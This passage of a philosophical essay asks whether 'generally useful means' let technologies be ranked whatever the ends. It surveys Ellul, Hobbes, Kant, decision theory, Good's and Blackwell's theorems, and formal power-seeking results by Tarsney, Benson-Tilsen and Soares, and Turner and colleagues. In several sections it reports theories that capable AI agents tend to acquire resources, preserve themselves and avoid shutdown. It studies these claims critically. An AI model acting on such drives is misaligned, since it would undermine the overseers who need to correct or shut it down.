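# Can One Technology Be Better Than Another Whatever the Ends? The Argument from Generally Useful Means

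## The claim that some means serve almost any end

A convergent instrumental good is a means that helps with a wide range of ends. The usual examples are money, energy, computing power and survival. An end is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an agent is anything that acts on what it wants, such as a person, a firm, a state or perhaps a machine. The idea of convergent instrumental goods appears in moral philosophy, the study of international politics and AI safety research. It also bears on an older dispute about whether one technology can be better than another whatever people use it for.

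That dispute belongs to the debate over technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that societies adapt to it more than they steer it. Determinists need some property that makes one method displace another. They usually name efficiency, or say that the winning method was more advanced. This section uses "technical superiority" for both.

### Ellul's "one best way"

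The French historian, sociologist and lay theologian Jacques Ellul made an uncompromising version of the claim in *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954 and in English in 1964. The book is about "technique". Matlack (2014) explains in *Confronting the Technological Society* that Ellul applied this word beyond machines to every rationally ordered method for making a human activity more efficient, including propaganda and administration.

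Ellul held that technique follows the formula "the one best way". In his view, once people have measured and calculated which available method is most efficient, they have nothing left to decide. He called this automatism, and he thought people no more really choose between two technical methods than they choose whether 4 is greater than 3. A manager who adopts the more efficient method is only recording a result, which a machine could also do.

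Ellul's own text contains two qualifications. He wrote that there is no choice "if a desired result is stipulated", and he judged technical activities superior from the point of view of yield, which he took to be the one that most interests modern people. His examples also depend on which result is desired. Industrialists concentrated their plants and later tried to break them up again; others gave up a high-output system for a steadier one that might produce less per head. Ellul counted both as improvements of "the method in itself". But steady output and high output are different goals, and a firm that moves from one to the other seems to have changed its mind about which it wants. One method can be better than another in the way that 4 is greater than 3 only after someone has decided what to count.

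Critics argue that a method is efficient only for some end, so "the most efficient method" doesn't identify any method until an end is specified. In heating a house, for example, someone who wants low bills may do best with a gas boiler, if gas is cheap in the area. Someone who can't bear noise will prefer electric radiators, and someone who wants to depend on no supplier will put in a wood stove and plant trees. All three can measure as carefully as Ellul could ask and still buy different things. Efficiency is the ratio of what one gets to what one puts in, so they can't compare methods until they specify both quantities, such as heat per unit of fuel, per euro or per hour of chopping.

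### The reply in four steps

A defender of Ellul can grant all of that and count something else. The argument runs:

1. Some means widen what an agent can do. They enlarge its option set, which is everything the agent could bring about from where it stands, including chances of outcomes.
2. A wider range of options is better for nearly any end.
3. Different means of this kind fit on one scale, so that anyone can tell which of two bundles contains more.
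4. A method that yields more of them is therefore superior, whatever the ends.

In the house example, suppose the gas boiler leaves its owner €600 a year better off than any other system would. The lover of quiet could spend that money on soundproofing, and the person who distrusts suppliers could put it towards solar panels, so perhaps all three buyers should have chosen the boiler. This argument nearly works, but it fails if €600 doesn't buy enough soundproofing. It is also shaky for the buyer who distrusts suppliers, because money is useful only where somebody is selling.

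If the whole argument succeeded, it would provide an ends-independent measure, a ranking of methods that one can make without knowing or choosing the ends they will serve. One obvious slip is the change in wording from "nearly any end" in the second step to "whatever the ends" in the fourth. A less obvious one is the move from means to methods. More money may be good for almost anyone, but a method that brings in money also has other effects, such as noise.

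### What "better" means here

Decision theory gives the standard account of "better for an end". A utility function assigns each outcome a number that represents how well that outcome satisfies the agent's ends. Because outcomes are usually uncertain, the agent ranks its actions by expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities given the action.

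$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} p(o \mid a)\, u(o)$$

Suppose the buyer who cares about bills rates the gas boiler at 9 if gas prices hold and 1 if they jump, and puts the chance of a jump at one in four. The boiler's expected utility is 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 1 = 7, which is higher than the 6 that a wood stove is certain to give. If the chance of a jump were one in two, the boiler's expected utility would be 5, which is lower than the stove's.

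The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave the usual argument for why an agent's choices should fit this pattern in a conference talk of March 2008, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). By the expected utility theorem, which goes back to John von Neumann, an agent must act as if it were maximising some utility function, or else others can exploit it. Omohundro gives the example of a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This traveller will keep going round the three cities, using up time and energy without ending up any better off by their own standards. But the threat is weaker than it sounds, because, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), an agent that doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by having some incoherent beliefs, and saves itself the effort of correcting them.

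The theorem places almost no limit on what the agent wants. A utility function can represent selfless ends or trivial ones. It gives one agent a complete ordering, in which every pair of outcomes has a ranking (ties allowed). An ends-independent measure is harder to construct because it has to work across many utility functions at once. The example below returns to the three buyers, with invented utilities and an old oil boiler added to the list.

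| Heating system | Buyer who wants low cost | Buyer who wants quiet | Buyer who wants independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas boiler | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Electric radiators | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| Wood stove | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| Old oil boiler | 5 | 4 | 2 |

The gas boiler is at least as good as the oil boiler for every buyer and better for two of them. Decision theorists call this relation dominance. The wood stove also dominates the oil boiler. The four systems form six pairs, and dominance ranks only these two. In each of the other four pairs, different buyers prefer different systems. A ranking that leaves some pairs unranked is a partial ordering.

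One can fill the gaps by adding up each row, which puts the wood stove first with 23. But the size of the units in a utility function is arbitrary. Multiplying every number in the quiet-lover's column by ten leaves that buyer's ranking of everything, including gambles, unchanged, yet it puts the electric radiators first, with 105 to the stove's 95. Unlike dominance, totals and averages require someone to decide how much weight to give one person's ends relative to another's.

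### Every end, most ends, or the ends people have

"Better for nearly any end" can mean three rather different things, and people who use the argument tend to slide between them.

Saying that one technology is better than another "whatever the ends" can mean that it is better for every end, or dominant across all possible utility functions. Only this reading would justify the words "whatever the ends", and a single counterexample refutes it. Possible counterexamples include a monk who wants to be poor and, in a case Bostrom raises, an agent whose ends include not knowing certain facts. A defender will say that the monk can always give the money away. Sometimes that is a good answer, but whether it works in general depends on what belongs in an option set.

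The claim can mean that one technology is better than another for *most possible ends*. This reading allows exceptions such as the monk, but it requires some way of counting ends or assigning probabilities to them. The mathematical theorems on power-seeking take this form. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, J. Dmitri Gallow also tests the claim in this form, by considering agents with randomly selected desires.

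Or it can mean *better for the ends people actually have*. This is a claim about human beings, to be supported by history and observation. John Rawls's "primary goods", the things citizens want whatever else they want, are a similar idea. This may well be the most believable of the three meanings, but it is the only one that gives up ends-independence, because it rests on facts about what people want, which could have been different or could change.

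A means that serves every end serves the ends of living people, but one that serves most possible ends may not. Bostrom pictures human minds as a small, tight cluster within the space of all possible minds. If he is right, a means could help with 99 per cent of possible ends and be useless to everyone alive, or be useful to everyone alive and to hardly any other possible agent.

### Hobbes, Kant, Omohundro, Bostrom

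The first two steps are old. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes defined a person's power as their "present means, to obtain some future apparent Good", without specifying what that good is. Some powers, such as strength or eloquence, belong to the person by nature; others, such as riches, reputation and friends, are instruments for acquiring more. In the next chapter, Hobbes denied that there is a greatest good or final aim of the kind described by older moral philosophers, but he attributed to all mankind a restless desire for "power after power". He thought people sometimes want more power in the hope of greater pleasure, but also because they can't otherwise be sure of keeping the means to live well that they already have. Hobbes was describing people as they are, and he held that they all seek power without sharing a final end.

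Hobbes was much less helpful to anyone who wants a single scale. He wrote that a person's worth is a price, the amount others would give for the use of that person's power, and that it depends on their need and judgement. An able commander fetches a high price in war but not in peace, while an honest judge is worth more in peace than in war. Even riches count as power only when joined with generosity, because a rich miser attracts envy and has nobody to defend him. Prices do put unlike things on one scale, but buyers set them according to their own ends.

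In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), Kant observed that parents can't know which ends their children will have later in life, so they have them taught a great many things, to be useful for "all sorts of arbitrary ends". This differs from Hobbes's argument, in which people want general means for fear of losing what they have. Kant thought his reasoning strong enough to conclude that a rational being necessarily wills to develop its talents. He also saw that it leaves out whether the ends are good. Instructions for curing a patient and for poisoning one are equally good as instructions, and parents busy with skills commonly neglect to teach children to judge which ends are worth having.

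Kant's view of happiness raises a problem for the version about actual ends. He thought all human beings have happiness as an end, but he doubted that the usual all-purpose means reliably serve it. Riches may bring anxiety and envy, knowledge may only make people more aware of evils they can't avoid, and a long life may be a long misery. He allowed that some habits, such as frugality, promote well-being on average. But if he was even partly right, agreement on the end doesn't settle which means are generally good for it.

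Omohundro applied the idea to machines. His paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in a conference volume in 2008, describes "drives", or tendencies that any sufficiently advanced AI system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. One is to acquire resources. In the talk he listed space, time, free energy and matter, and said that having more of these helps with "almost all goals". His running example is a robot built only to play chess. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) explains why such a robot would want computing power, to run its algorithms, and money, for chess books and tutors. This is only one example, and extending the claim to almost all goals depends on how generally useful the listed resources are.

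Bostrom developed the drives into his "instrumental convergence thesis". It says that certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discussed self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He argued that an agent with mature technology could process matter and energy to serve almost any goal. But an agent without the technology to use extra resources may find them not worth acquiring, and he said that powerful rivals complicate the reasoning in ways nobody yet fully understood.

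Bostrom conceded the critics' point in his discussion of technology. Mechanised looms made textile production more efficient, but the handloom weavers whose skills they made worthless may have had good reasons to oppose them. He concluded that if better technology is to count as a convergent aim, one must judge its costs and benefits by "some specified agents' final values". The weavers needn't have had unusual ends. They may have wanted income, as the mill owners did. Nearly every agent finds it useful to have more money itself, and a loom that gives more to one person can leave another with less. An observer can use convergence in this sense to predict what agents will pursue, but not yet to rank the mechanised loom above the hand loom.

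### What the reply would do for Ellul

Ellul compared choosing between methods to seeing that 4 is greater than 3, but he did not say what the numbers measured. If money, energy and other generally useful means really fit on one scale, the numbers could measure how much of them each method yields. The method that yields more would then be better for both the monk and the mill owner. Each person could consider only their own ends and still choose the same method as everyone else. Technical choice would be automatic in roughly Ellul's sense, even if people shared no end.

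This would also repair a weakness in how he put things. Heystee (2023), in *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*, observes that Ellul often wrote as if technique were an agent with a will of its own, though he did not literally mean it, and reads him as describing a society organised around efficiency in place of any human end. On the argument from generally useful means, nobody has to want efficiency for its own sake. Ordinary people with ordinary, conflicting ends would be enough. Ellul's warning that those who keep to traditional or moral means must suffer defeat would fit in too, given that survival is itself a convergent instrumental good. (He did not welcome any of this, and later argued for an ethic of non-power, of declining means one could have.)

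The argument would have to be strong, however, because "one best way" requires a single best method, and dominance often doesn't provide one. In the heating table, dominance rules out the old oil boiler but leaves three other systems. To choose among them, the household still has to consider what it wants.

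## When a wider range of options is better for every end

Suppose the household from the heating example already has the wood stove, and someone installs the gas boiler beside it free of charge. Replacing the stove with the boiler would have suited the buyer who wants low bills and annoyed the other two. But nobody has a reason to object to adding the boiler, because the household can still heat with wood as before, and the buyer who distrusts suppliers never has to light the boiler. In cases like this, the second step of the reply (that a wider range of options is better for nearly any end) can be proved for every end.

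### Tarsney's decision trees

The philosopher Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, works with decision trees, which are branching diagrams with two kinds of fork. The agent chooses the branch at some forks, and chance determines it at the others, with fixed probabilities. Every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes, and Tarsney assumes there are at least three. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at each of its own forks, which may include tossing a coin. Each strategy therefore gives every outcome a probability, and decision theorists call this list of probabilities a lottery. The agent's option set at any point in the tree consists of all the lotteries that its strategies can produce from there.

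An agent that maximises expected utility judges a position by the best lottery it offers. If $S$ is the option set and $u$ the agent's utility function, the position is worth

$$V_u(S) = \max_{l \in S} \sum_{o} l(o)\, u(o)$$

With three outcomes, we can draw the possible lotteries as points in a triangle. Each corner is the certainty of one outcome, and every other point is a mixture of outcomes. An option set is a region of the triangle. The region is convex, because an agent that can get two lotteries can also get any lottery on the straight line between them by tossing a suitably weighted coin.

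Tarsney gives four definitions of power, and the two simplest yield the strongest results. Under *inclusion*, one position confers more power than another if its option set contains every option in the other's set and at least one more. Under the stricter definition, *interiority*, the larger set must also extend beyond the smaller one in every direction, so that the smaller set doesn't touch its edge.

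For example, an agent can at first choose any probabilities for three outcomes, A, B and C, as long as each gets at least 0.2. It then gains a resource that lowers the minimum to 0.1 for all three, which satisfies interiority. A more specialised resource would lower the minimum for C alone, which satisfies only inclusion. The table gives the highest expected utility that three different agents can reach.

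| Utilities of A, B, C | Every minimum 0.2 | Every minimum 0.1 | Minimum 0.1 for C only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The agent in the top row wants A most, so it leaves B and C at their minimums and puts the rest on A. That gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.70 without the resource and 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.85 with it. The agent in the middle row only wants to avoid A, and its best figure rises from 0.8 to 0.9. In general, if $m$ is the highest of the three utilities, lowering every minimum to 0.1 adds

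$$0.1 \times \left[(m-u_A) + (m-u_B) + (m-u_C)\right]$$

None of the three brackets can be negative, and they are all zero only for an agent that doesn't care which outcome it gets.

Tarsney's Proposition 2 extends this point to any number of outcomes. If one option set lies in the interior of another, every agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes prefers the larger set. This is because the larger set contains every lottery close enough to the agent's best lottery in the smaller set. The agent can therefore move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one and stay within the larger set. It prefers the resulting lottery to every lottery in the smaller set.

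Inclusion guarantees only that no agent does worse, since the old best lottery is still available. Some agents may gain nothing, like the two in the table who rate C at 1 and have no use for a way of avoiding it. Proposition 1 therefore concerns an agent with randomly chosen ends. Tarsney assumes that the random process favours no outcome over another in advance, rules out no region of possible utility functions, and has zero probability of producing an agent that is indifferent to everything. Such an agent is more likely to pick the larger option set than the smaller one. Take the resource that affects only C, and ignore ties. One time in three, C is the agent's favourite outcome, and the agent chooses between the two positions with equal probability. Otherwise it takes the resource, so overall it takes the resource five times in six.

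Since no agent prefers the smaller set, the general proof only has to show that some agents prefer the larger. Tarsney picks a lottery that only the larger set contains. Because the smaller set has no dents, a straight line can separate that lottery from the whole smaller set. Lotteries that an agent values equally lie along parallel straight lines in the triangle, so the dividing line belongs to some possible utility function, and an agent with that function values the new lottery above everything in the smaller set. The same is true of agents with slightly different utility functions, so the random process has a real chance of producing one of them.

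The same line also limits how far technologies can be ranked this way. If the old option set contains even one lottery that the new one lacks, some utility function favours the old position. One position is therefore at least as good as another for every end only if its option set contains the other's. Suppose that a resource lowers the minimum for A and B to 0.1 but raises the minimum for C to 0.3. The agent now decides where half of the probability goes, up from two fifths, so in an ordinary sense it has more control. Yet the agent in the top row of the table drops from 0.70 to 0.65.

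### Free information

Free information is the clearest real example of inclusion. Tarsney points out that an agent that learns something before it acts can always plan to do the same thing whatever it learns, so it keeps every lottery it had and usually gains new ones.

The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof in 1967 that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. He was answering a puzzle from A. J. Ayer. Suppose a horse has one probability of winning given a little evidence and another given a lot. If both are calculated correctly, why should anyone prefer to bet on the second? Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces versions of Good's argument back to Frank Ramsey, to the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson in 1931 and to Leonard Savage in 1954.

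Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, illustrate Good's theorem with a one-dollar bet, at even odds, on a horse. Suppose the punter gives the horse an even chance, so that betting and not betting are both worth nothing on average. A tipster offers a free forecast, which the punter expects to be favourable half the time. The punter would give the horse a 70 per cent chance after a favourable forecast and a 30 per cent chance after an unfavourable one. A punter who listens will therefore bet only after a favourable forecast. That bet gains 40 cents on average, and the punter expects to make it half the time, so listening is worth 20 cents.

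In general, let $f(j,k)$ be the expected utility of act $j$ if the observation has result $k$, multiplied by the probability of that result. Good's theorem then comes down to an inequality:

$$\sum_{k} \max_{j} f(j,k) \;\ge\; \max_{j} \sum_{k} f(j,k)$$

On the left, the agent chooses the best act separately for each result, while on the right it must choose one act for all of them. Ahmed and Salow compare this with a government that wants to maximise income and can either impose one tax regime on the whole United States or choose the best regime for each state. Choosing state by state can't bring in less, because the government could still choose the same regime everywhere. Torsell explains that the two sides are equal when the same acts would be best whatever the observation showed.

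Good's theorem compares some information with none. Ranking two sources requires a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in 1951 and 1953. An *information source* here means anything whose reports depend on the state of the world, such as a blood test or a witness. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out three conditions that Blackwell proved equivalent. First, the worse source is a degraded copy of the better one, so that somebody with only the better source's reports could reproduce the worse source's by adding random noise. Second, the better source makes possible every strategy that the worse one does. Third, every decision-maker, whatever their prior beliefs and whatever they stand to win or lose, finds the better source at least as useful. Comparing the two instruments physically, or comparing the options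 they make possible, is therefore enough to establish whether one is at least as good as the other for every end. The proof in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) depends on the same dividing line that Tarsney uses.

That textbook's example is an instrument that shows which of two states holds and is right three times in four. Two readings with independent errors are at least as useful as one, because anybody can ignore the second. But the second reading doesn't help everyone. Somebody who starts at fifty-fifty and only has to guess the state will be right 75 per cent of the time either way. If the readings agree, they support the first guess, and if they disagree, the person is back at fifty-fifty and may as well keep that guess. The second reading can help someone who starts at the same odds but will operate only if at least 85 per cent sure, because one reading makes them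 at most 75 per cent sure and two that agree make them 90 per cent sure.

Most pairs of sources aren't related like this. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2019), in *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again*, call Blackwell's ranking "a demanding condition". When there are two possible states, the better source must allow, for any test based on the other source, a test with lower rates of both false alarms and misses. *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets* (2022) describes two blood tests, neither of which meets this requirement against the other. The sensitive test practically never misses the disease but gives a false alarm for half of all healthy patients. The balanced test is wrong for about 18.4 per cent of sick patients and the same share of healthy ones.

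If a doctor treats everyone who tests positive among 1,000 patients, half of them ill, the sensitive test leads to 250 needless treatments and no missed cases, while the balanced test leads to 92 of each. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the balanced test is better, with 184 mistakes to 250. If a missed case is ten times as bad as a needless treatment, the balanced test does as much harm as 1,012 needless treatments, and the sensitive test still does only as much as 250. The doctor would then do better to ignore the balanced test and treat everybody, which leads to 500 needless treatments. The sensitive test becomes the better of the two when a missed case is more than about 1.7 times as bad as a needless treatment, and the doctor can't learn from facts about the tests whether it is.

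Statisticians can still order all tests by quantity of information, measured by how much each test is expected to reduce uncertainty. At even odds of disease, these two tests tie at about 0.22 nats (a nat is a unit of information, like the bit), but very few doctors would be indifferent between them. Mu and colleagues show that some pairs of sources that are unranked after one observation become ranked after many, but by their criterion these two tests would stay unranked however many independent repeats the doctor ordered. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), a study of people who make judgements with an AI system's help, likewise concludes that in medical classification, without Blackwell dominance, no ranking holds in every context and different decisions may favour different systems.

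### Resources that pay for themselves

Money and energy are harder cases than information, because people usually have to give something up to get them. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a mathematical model to test Omohundro's claim that almost any agent would acquire resources. Their model universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions, and what it can do in a region depends on what it has sent there. Actions may consume or produce resources. The agent's utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to the regions' final states, and it picks the strategy with the highest total.

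Benson-Tilsen and Soares then ask what the agent will do in a region whose state it doesn't care about. The answer depends on whether the region offers a "cheap lunch", a series of actions that never loses any of the resources put into it and at some point produces new ones. Their example is making solar panels, which takes a lot of energy that the panels later replace. A cheap lunch must also be compatible with the agent's other plans, using only resources those plans leave idle.

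With these definitions the proofs are short. Adding a compatible cheap lunch to a plan leaves everything else in the plan feasible, and the agent doesn't care about the region where the lunch takes place, so its utility can't fall. If the new resources also allow a plan better than any the agent could carry out without them, then every optimal strategy takes resources from the region. Another theorem covers an agent that does care about the region, up to some maximum amount. Say the agent can reach a utility of 10 in the other regions without the extra resources and 14 with them. If the region's own state can affect its utility by at most 3, it will take the resources, because 14 is more than 10 plus 3. If the region's state could affect its utility by 5, the theorem wouldn't apply, because 14 is less than 10 plus 5.

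A toy world made of bits illustrates this. An agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields a unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to flip a bit from 0 to 1 or back. It wants as many 1s as possible in some regions and doesn't care about one other region. As long as the regions it cares about start with enough 0s to flip, every optimal strategy burns all the bits in the region it doesn't care about, or all but one.

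Here "almost any end" covers only the ends of agents that care little about the place the resources come from. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge this, and they wrote the paper partly to warn whoever lives in such a place. But their result can't show that strip-mining a region is superior *whatever* the ends, since the inhabitants' ends are among those the theorem sets aside. The model also differs from the world. A reader of *Walkthrough of ‘Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals’*, an online summary, objected to the summary's statement that the paper had proven instrumental convergence. The reader expected the same pattern in a wide range of toy models, but thought one still has to ask how much the result changes when the model does, and how closely the model resembles reality.

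### What the proofs take for granted

Tarsney's propositions, the theorems of Good and Blackwell, and the cheap-lunch results all assume that the agent gives up nothing to get the gain, that the agent can leave it unused, and that nobody else reacts to it.

The no-cost condition is the most straightforward, but stricter than it may sound. In Good's theorem, as Ahmed and Salow stress, "free" means taking no time and giving up no opportunities, as well as costing no money. Benson-Tilsen and Soares include this condition in their definition of a cheap lunch. The gas boiler in the household's spare corner meets it only if nobody wanted the corner for anything else.

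An agent can't always leave information unused, the way it could leave money in a drawer. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who can first find out for free who the villain is. Knowing this would spoil the novel, and the reader can't then decide not to know. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) makes a similar point about agents who have only a range of probabilities and judge each plan by its worst case. Free information can't lower what such an agent is guaranteed if the agent is allowed to plan to ignore it, but it can if the agent has to act on it.

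Ahmed and Salow describe an odder case. A clock has one hand, sixty possible positions and no markings, and a person who glances at it can tell where the hand points only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of these are even, so the evidence favours "even", which is false. When the hand is at an even number, the evidence favours "odd" instead. Suppose this person can buy two bets at 60 cents each, one paying a dollar if the number is odd and the other paying a dollar if it is even. Before the glance, neither bet is worth buying. Afterwards, one of them seems worth buying, and it is always the losing one. Ahmed and Salow accept that philosophers disagree about whether this is the right description of what the person learns. The glance would be harmless to someone who could resolve in advance to refuse both bets and stick to it,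 but a person who has looked no longer wants to refuse both.

The condition that nobody reacts fails in another of Schwarz's cases. A reliable predictor has put money in one of two boxes, depending on whether she expected a certain person to look out of the window before choosing between them. If she expected a look, she put $1 in the black box; if not, she put $2 in the white one. The person thinks the two predictions equally likely. Without looking, they take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If they look, they learn whether it is raining, and also that she probably foresaw the look. They then take the black box, which by their original estimate is worth only 50 cents. (Schwarz's calculation uses causal decision theory, which counts only what an act brings about.) The condition can also fail in more ordinary situations. The €600 that the gas boiler saves will buy less soundproofing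 if every house in the street saves it too and the town has only one soundproofer, and rivals may respond to somebody's new means with much more hostility.

### Whether the results are trivial

One can object that all this is true by definition. Gallow has complained that if "power" just means being able to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, then it is obviously useful and no theorem is needed to show it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares partly agree. They say that anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious will find their theorems trivial too, and that they aimed to make the idea precise.

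Tarsney accepts that his first two propositions are elementary, but thinks them worth having partly because they cover several of the usual convergent instrumental goods. Survival is an example. A dead agent has only one lottery in its option set, and if a living agent could get much the same lottery by doing nothing, staying alive satisfies inclusion. Free information also satisfies inclusion. Money, energy and computing power may satisfy interiority, though Tarsney says this connection is weaker, because the assumption that they help with *any* end involves "quite a bit of idealization". He also notes that an agent might object to acquiring power as such, and that if agents can have such preferences about their own actions, the certainty in Proposition 2 disappears.

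His other reason is that an agent that strictly prefers a wider option set will give something up to get it. By Proposition 2, any agent that isn't indifferent to everything will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach a position that is better in the interiority sense. This prediction about behaviour doesn't follow from the meaning of a word.

This seems a fair answer to the charge of triviality. It helps little in ranking technologies, because the hard part is showing that one option set contains another, and Tarsney himself thinks that real choices will "rarely if ever" satisfy either relation. Most actions remove some option. The household that *replaces* its stove with a gas boiler gains €600 a year but can no longer heat the house when the gas is off, so neither option set contains the other.

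Tarsney's point about risk also shows that agents who all want a resource can disagree about whether to take it once getting it carries a risk. In the example with three outcomes, every agent with any preference among them wants the resource that lowers all the minimums to 0.1. If getting it carries some risk of ending up with one's own worst outcome for certain, the agent with utilities 1, 0.5 and 0 will accept a risk of up to 17.6 per cent, since 0.824 × 0.85 is about 0.70, the expected utility it already has. The agent with utilities 0, 1 and 1 will accept no more than 11.1 per cent. At a risk of 15 per cent, the first agent takes the resource and the second turns it down.

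## Theorems about what is better for most ends

Nearly every real choice closes some options as it opens others, so a defender of the reply has to weaken the claim from "better for every end" to "better for most ends". The defender then has to explain what "most" means, since there are infinitely many possible ends and nobody has a list of them.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) stated the claim precisely in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They work in reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a system learns to act by collecting numerical rewards. They wanted to know whether highly capable agents would tend to seek power even if nobody had made them want it.

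### POWER as an average over ends

In their model, the world is always in one of a finite number of states. At each step the agent takes an action, which determines the next state or the probability of each possible next state. A reward function assigns each state a number, which the agent receives whenever it is in that state. The reward function represents the agent's ends, as the utility function did earlier, but it applies to every state the agent passes through, not only the final one.

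Rewards count for less the later they come. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's worth by the discount rate γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1. A reward of 1 that is three steps away is worth 0.125 to an agent with γ = 0.5, and 0.97 to a more patient agent with γ = 0.99. For a reward function $R$, the optimal value $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the largest discounted total that an agent can collect starting from state $s$.

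An observer who doesn't know the agent's reward function can draw one at random, work out the optimal value, and average over many such draws. Turner and colleagues define POWER, in capitals, as

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_R$ stands for the average over random reward functions. The formula leaves out $R(s)$, the reward for the present state, because the agent's choices can't affect it. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. The result is a weighted average of the rewards the agent can get from the next step on. With γ = 0.5, the next step has a weight of one half, the step after that a quarter, and so on.

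Their example is a very small world in which the agent starts by entering a left-hand room, a right-hand room or a dead end, and can never come back. The right-hand room has two states, $r_1$ and $r_2$, and the agent can settle in either. In the left-hand room it can settle in $l_1$, but from $l_2$ it has to return to $l_1$ at the next step. Each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.

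In the dead end the agent gets the same reward for ever. That reward is 1/2 on average, so the dead end's POWER is 1/2. From $r_1$ the agent will settle in whichever of the two states has the higher reward. The larger of two such random numbers is 2/3 on average, so the POWER of $r_1$ is 2/3. (With $k$ states to settle in, it would be $k/(k+1)$, which means that going from nine states to ten adds less than 0.01.)

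The left-hand room takes a little more work. Starting from $l_1$, the agent can stay or visit $l_2$, so at the first step it gets the better of the two rewards, 2/3 on average. At the second step it will be in $l_1$ in either case: if $l_1$ is better it has stayed put, and if $l_2$ is better it has had to come back. The reward for $l_1$ alone is 1/2 on average. The same two steps then repeat, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, so the POWER of $l_1$ is

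$$\frac{\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{2}\gamma}{1+\gamma}$$

This comes to about 0.61 at γ = 0.5, between the figures for the dead end and the right-hand room. Having to come back lowers the figure more for a patient agent, so it drops to 0.59 at γ = 0.9.

All these numbers depend on the distribution of reward functions. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only possible reward function rewarded only the dead end, the dead end would have the highest possible POWER. So they looked for a comparison that would hold, in some sense, whatever distribution one started with.

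### "Most" as a count of reassignments

Suppose one action leads to a choice of three final states and another leads to a single final state. If rewards are assigned by a random process that treats the four states alike, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. The action that leads to three states is therefore best for three in four reward functions. This holds even if the rewards aren't drawn from a uniform distribution.

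The argument also works without random numbers. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) uses the video game Pac-Man as an example. Suppose Pac-Man can either die at once or survive and end up with a cherry or an apple, and the utilities of these three outcomes are 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death has the highest utility in two of the six possible orders, and one of the fruits does in the other four. Any three different numbers would give the same count.

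Turner and colleagues define "most" by this kind of count. They take a reward function and list every way of reassigning its rewards to the states. A comparison holds for most reward functions if, for every starting reward function, at least as many of the reassignments agree with the comparison as disagree. Because a tie is enough, "most" can mean half, which is much weaker than the word's ordinary meaning.

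The central theorem can compare states that have no options in common. From $l_1$ the agent can stay where it is or alternate between $l_1$ and $l_2$. If we rename $l_1$ as $r_1$ and $l_2$ as $r_2$, these options become staying in $r_1$ and alternating between $r_1$ and $r_2$. The agent has both options at $r_1$ in the right-hand room, and it can also move to $r_2$ and stay there. The options at $r_1$ therefore contain a relabelled copy of the options at $l_1$. Whenever one state's options contain a relabelled copy of another's, the first state has at least as much POWER as the second for most ways of drawing the rewards, at every discount rate.

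The proof works by swapping. Let $R$ be a reward function that makes $l_1$ worth more than $r_1$, and let $R'$ be the same function after the two rooms have exchanged rewards. Then, leaving out γ and the star to save space,

$$V_{R'}(r_1) \;\ge\; V_R(l_1) \;>\; V_R(r_1) \;\ge\; V_{R'}(l_1)$$

The left inequality holds because, after the exchange, $r_1$ offers everything that $l_1$ used to offer. The right one holds because $l_1$ now offers only things that $r_1$ used to offer. Each vote for $l_1$ can therefore be matched with a different vote for $r_1$, so the left-hand room can at most tie.

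POWER is an average over reward functions, so the full theorem counts whole probability distributions over reward functions, and the exchange applies to each distribution as a whole. When a distribution treats all states alike, every exchange leaves it unchanged, so it is the only one to count. Under that distribution, $r_1$ must have at least as much POWER as $l_1$, as in the worked example.

A related theorem shows that, under stricter conditions, an action that keeps more options open is optimal for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues infer that agents that maximise their long-run average reward will tend to avoid shutdown, because shutdown is a single state they can never leave, and the world usually contains many other states where they could settle.

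They also caution in a footnote that each majority concerns only one pair of positions, which matters to anyone who wants a single scale. The voters who put the dead end below the left-hand room need not be the ones who put the left-hand room below the right-hand room, so the theorem doesn't establish a majority for the whole three-place ranking.

### Relabelling in Tarsney's decision trees

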